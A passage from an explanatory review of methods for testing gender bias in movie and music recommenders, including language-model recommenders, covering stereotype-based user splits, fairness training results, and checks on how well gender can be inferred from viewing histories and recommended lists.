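| All | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

The name raises the hit rate for the first group and lowers it for the second, so the overall rate stays at 0.30. If hits rose in both groups, the model would have learned something useful about women's tastes in general, whereas a fall in both would mean that what it had learned was wrong. Ratings add information that hits miss, because people sometimes watch what others expect them to like and then rate it poorly.

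Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, suggest a way to divide users by whether they fit gender stereotypes. In their survey of 630 people, liking action, war or adventure films predicted that a respondent was a man, while liking family, animated, romantic or drama films predicted a woman. They then count how many of a user's films fall into each set of genres. A woman deviates from the stereotype if she has more films from the "male" genres than from the "female" ones, and a tie counts as fitting it. The result depends on how common each genre is, so comparing a user's counts with the average user's would be fairer. The tester should also divide the users before looking at the held-out films.

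Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, used data on real choices to train conventional recommenders to remove clues to gender from their internal descriptions of users. With one type of recommender, recall in the top 20 barely changed on MovieLens-1M, from 0.230 to 0.227, but fell from 0.227 to 0.203 on Last.fm. With a second type, recall fell on both datasets. The clues to gender may therefore also carry useful information about taste, particularly in music, although the method may have removed information unrelated to gender as well.

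People may not want a system to infer attributes they haven't stated, even if this improves its predictions, so researchers need to ask them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that used their answers to a survey, or one with no personal information. Participants talked to their chatbot about relationships for five days. How useful they found it and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A similar study about films could also show people what the system had inferred about them and ask whether it should use that information.

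### Checking whether a history is neutral

A person's film or music history can also imply attributes such as age or gender, so a tester should check how well a model can guess the attribute from the history alone before calling a prompt neutral. *ITDR* (2025), a set of training tasks for recommendation models, includes a prompt suited to this check. The prompt lists 20 films that "he/she" likes, including *The Graduate* and *Casablanca*, and asks for the person's age group, gender and occupation.

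Accuracy alone is misleading for these guesses because most users in the datasets are men. Xin and colleagues assigned language models different personas, had them guess each user's gender from the user's history, and took a majority vote. The table compares the vote's results with those of always guessing "male". The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores, assuming the usual proportions of men and women in each dataset.

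| Data | Guess | Accuracy | Men identified | Women identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | always "male" | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| MovieLens-1M | majority vote | 76% | 83% | 59% |
| Last.fm-360K | always "male" | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| Last.fm-360K | majority vote | 72% | 80% | 49% |

The Last.fm histories contain some information about gender, even though the vote is less accurate than always guessing "male". The vote correctly identifies about half the women and mislabels only a fifth of the men. The average of the last two columns is a better measure than accuracy because it is 50 percent for any guess that ignores the history. It is about 71 percent for films and 64 percent for music.

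The tester should also train a separate classifier to predict gender from the histories, since the ECP-Bench results suggest that a chat model can miss clues that a trained model finds. Comparing the classifier's accuracy with that of the chat model's own guesses shows how much of the available information the chat model picks up. If the chat model guesses gender well without a label, its "neutral" list may already reflect gender, so a small label effect wouldn't show that gender has little influence on its predictions.

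The recommended lists need the same check. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) inferred users' attributes from what a system recommended to them. On MovieLens-1M, its best accuracy was 0.764 for gender, 0.465 for the seven age bands and 0.214 for the 21 occupations. Always choosing the largest group would score about 0.72, 0.35 and 0.13. A list made only from a user's history can't contain more information about their gender than the history does, but it can make that information easier to detect. If a classifier predicts gender much better from the recommendations than from an equally long sample of the history, the model has probably shifted its recommendations towards the typical taste of the user's gender.
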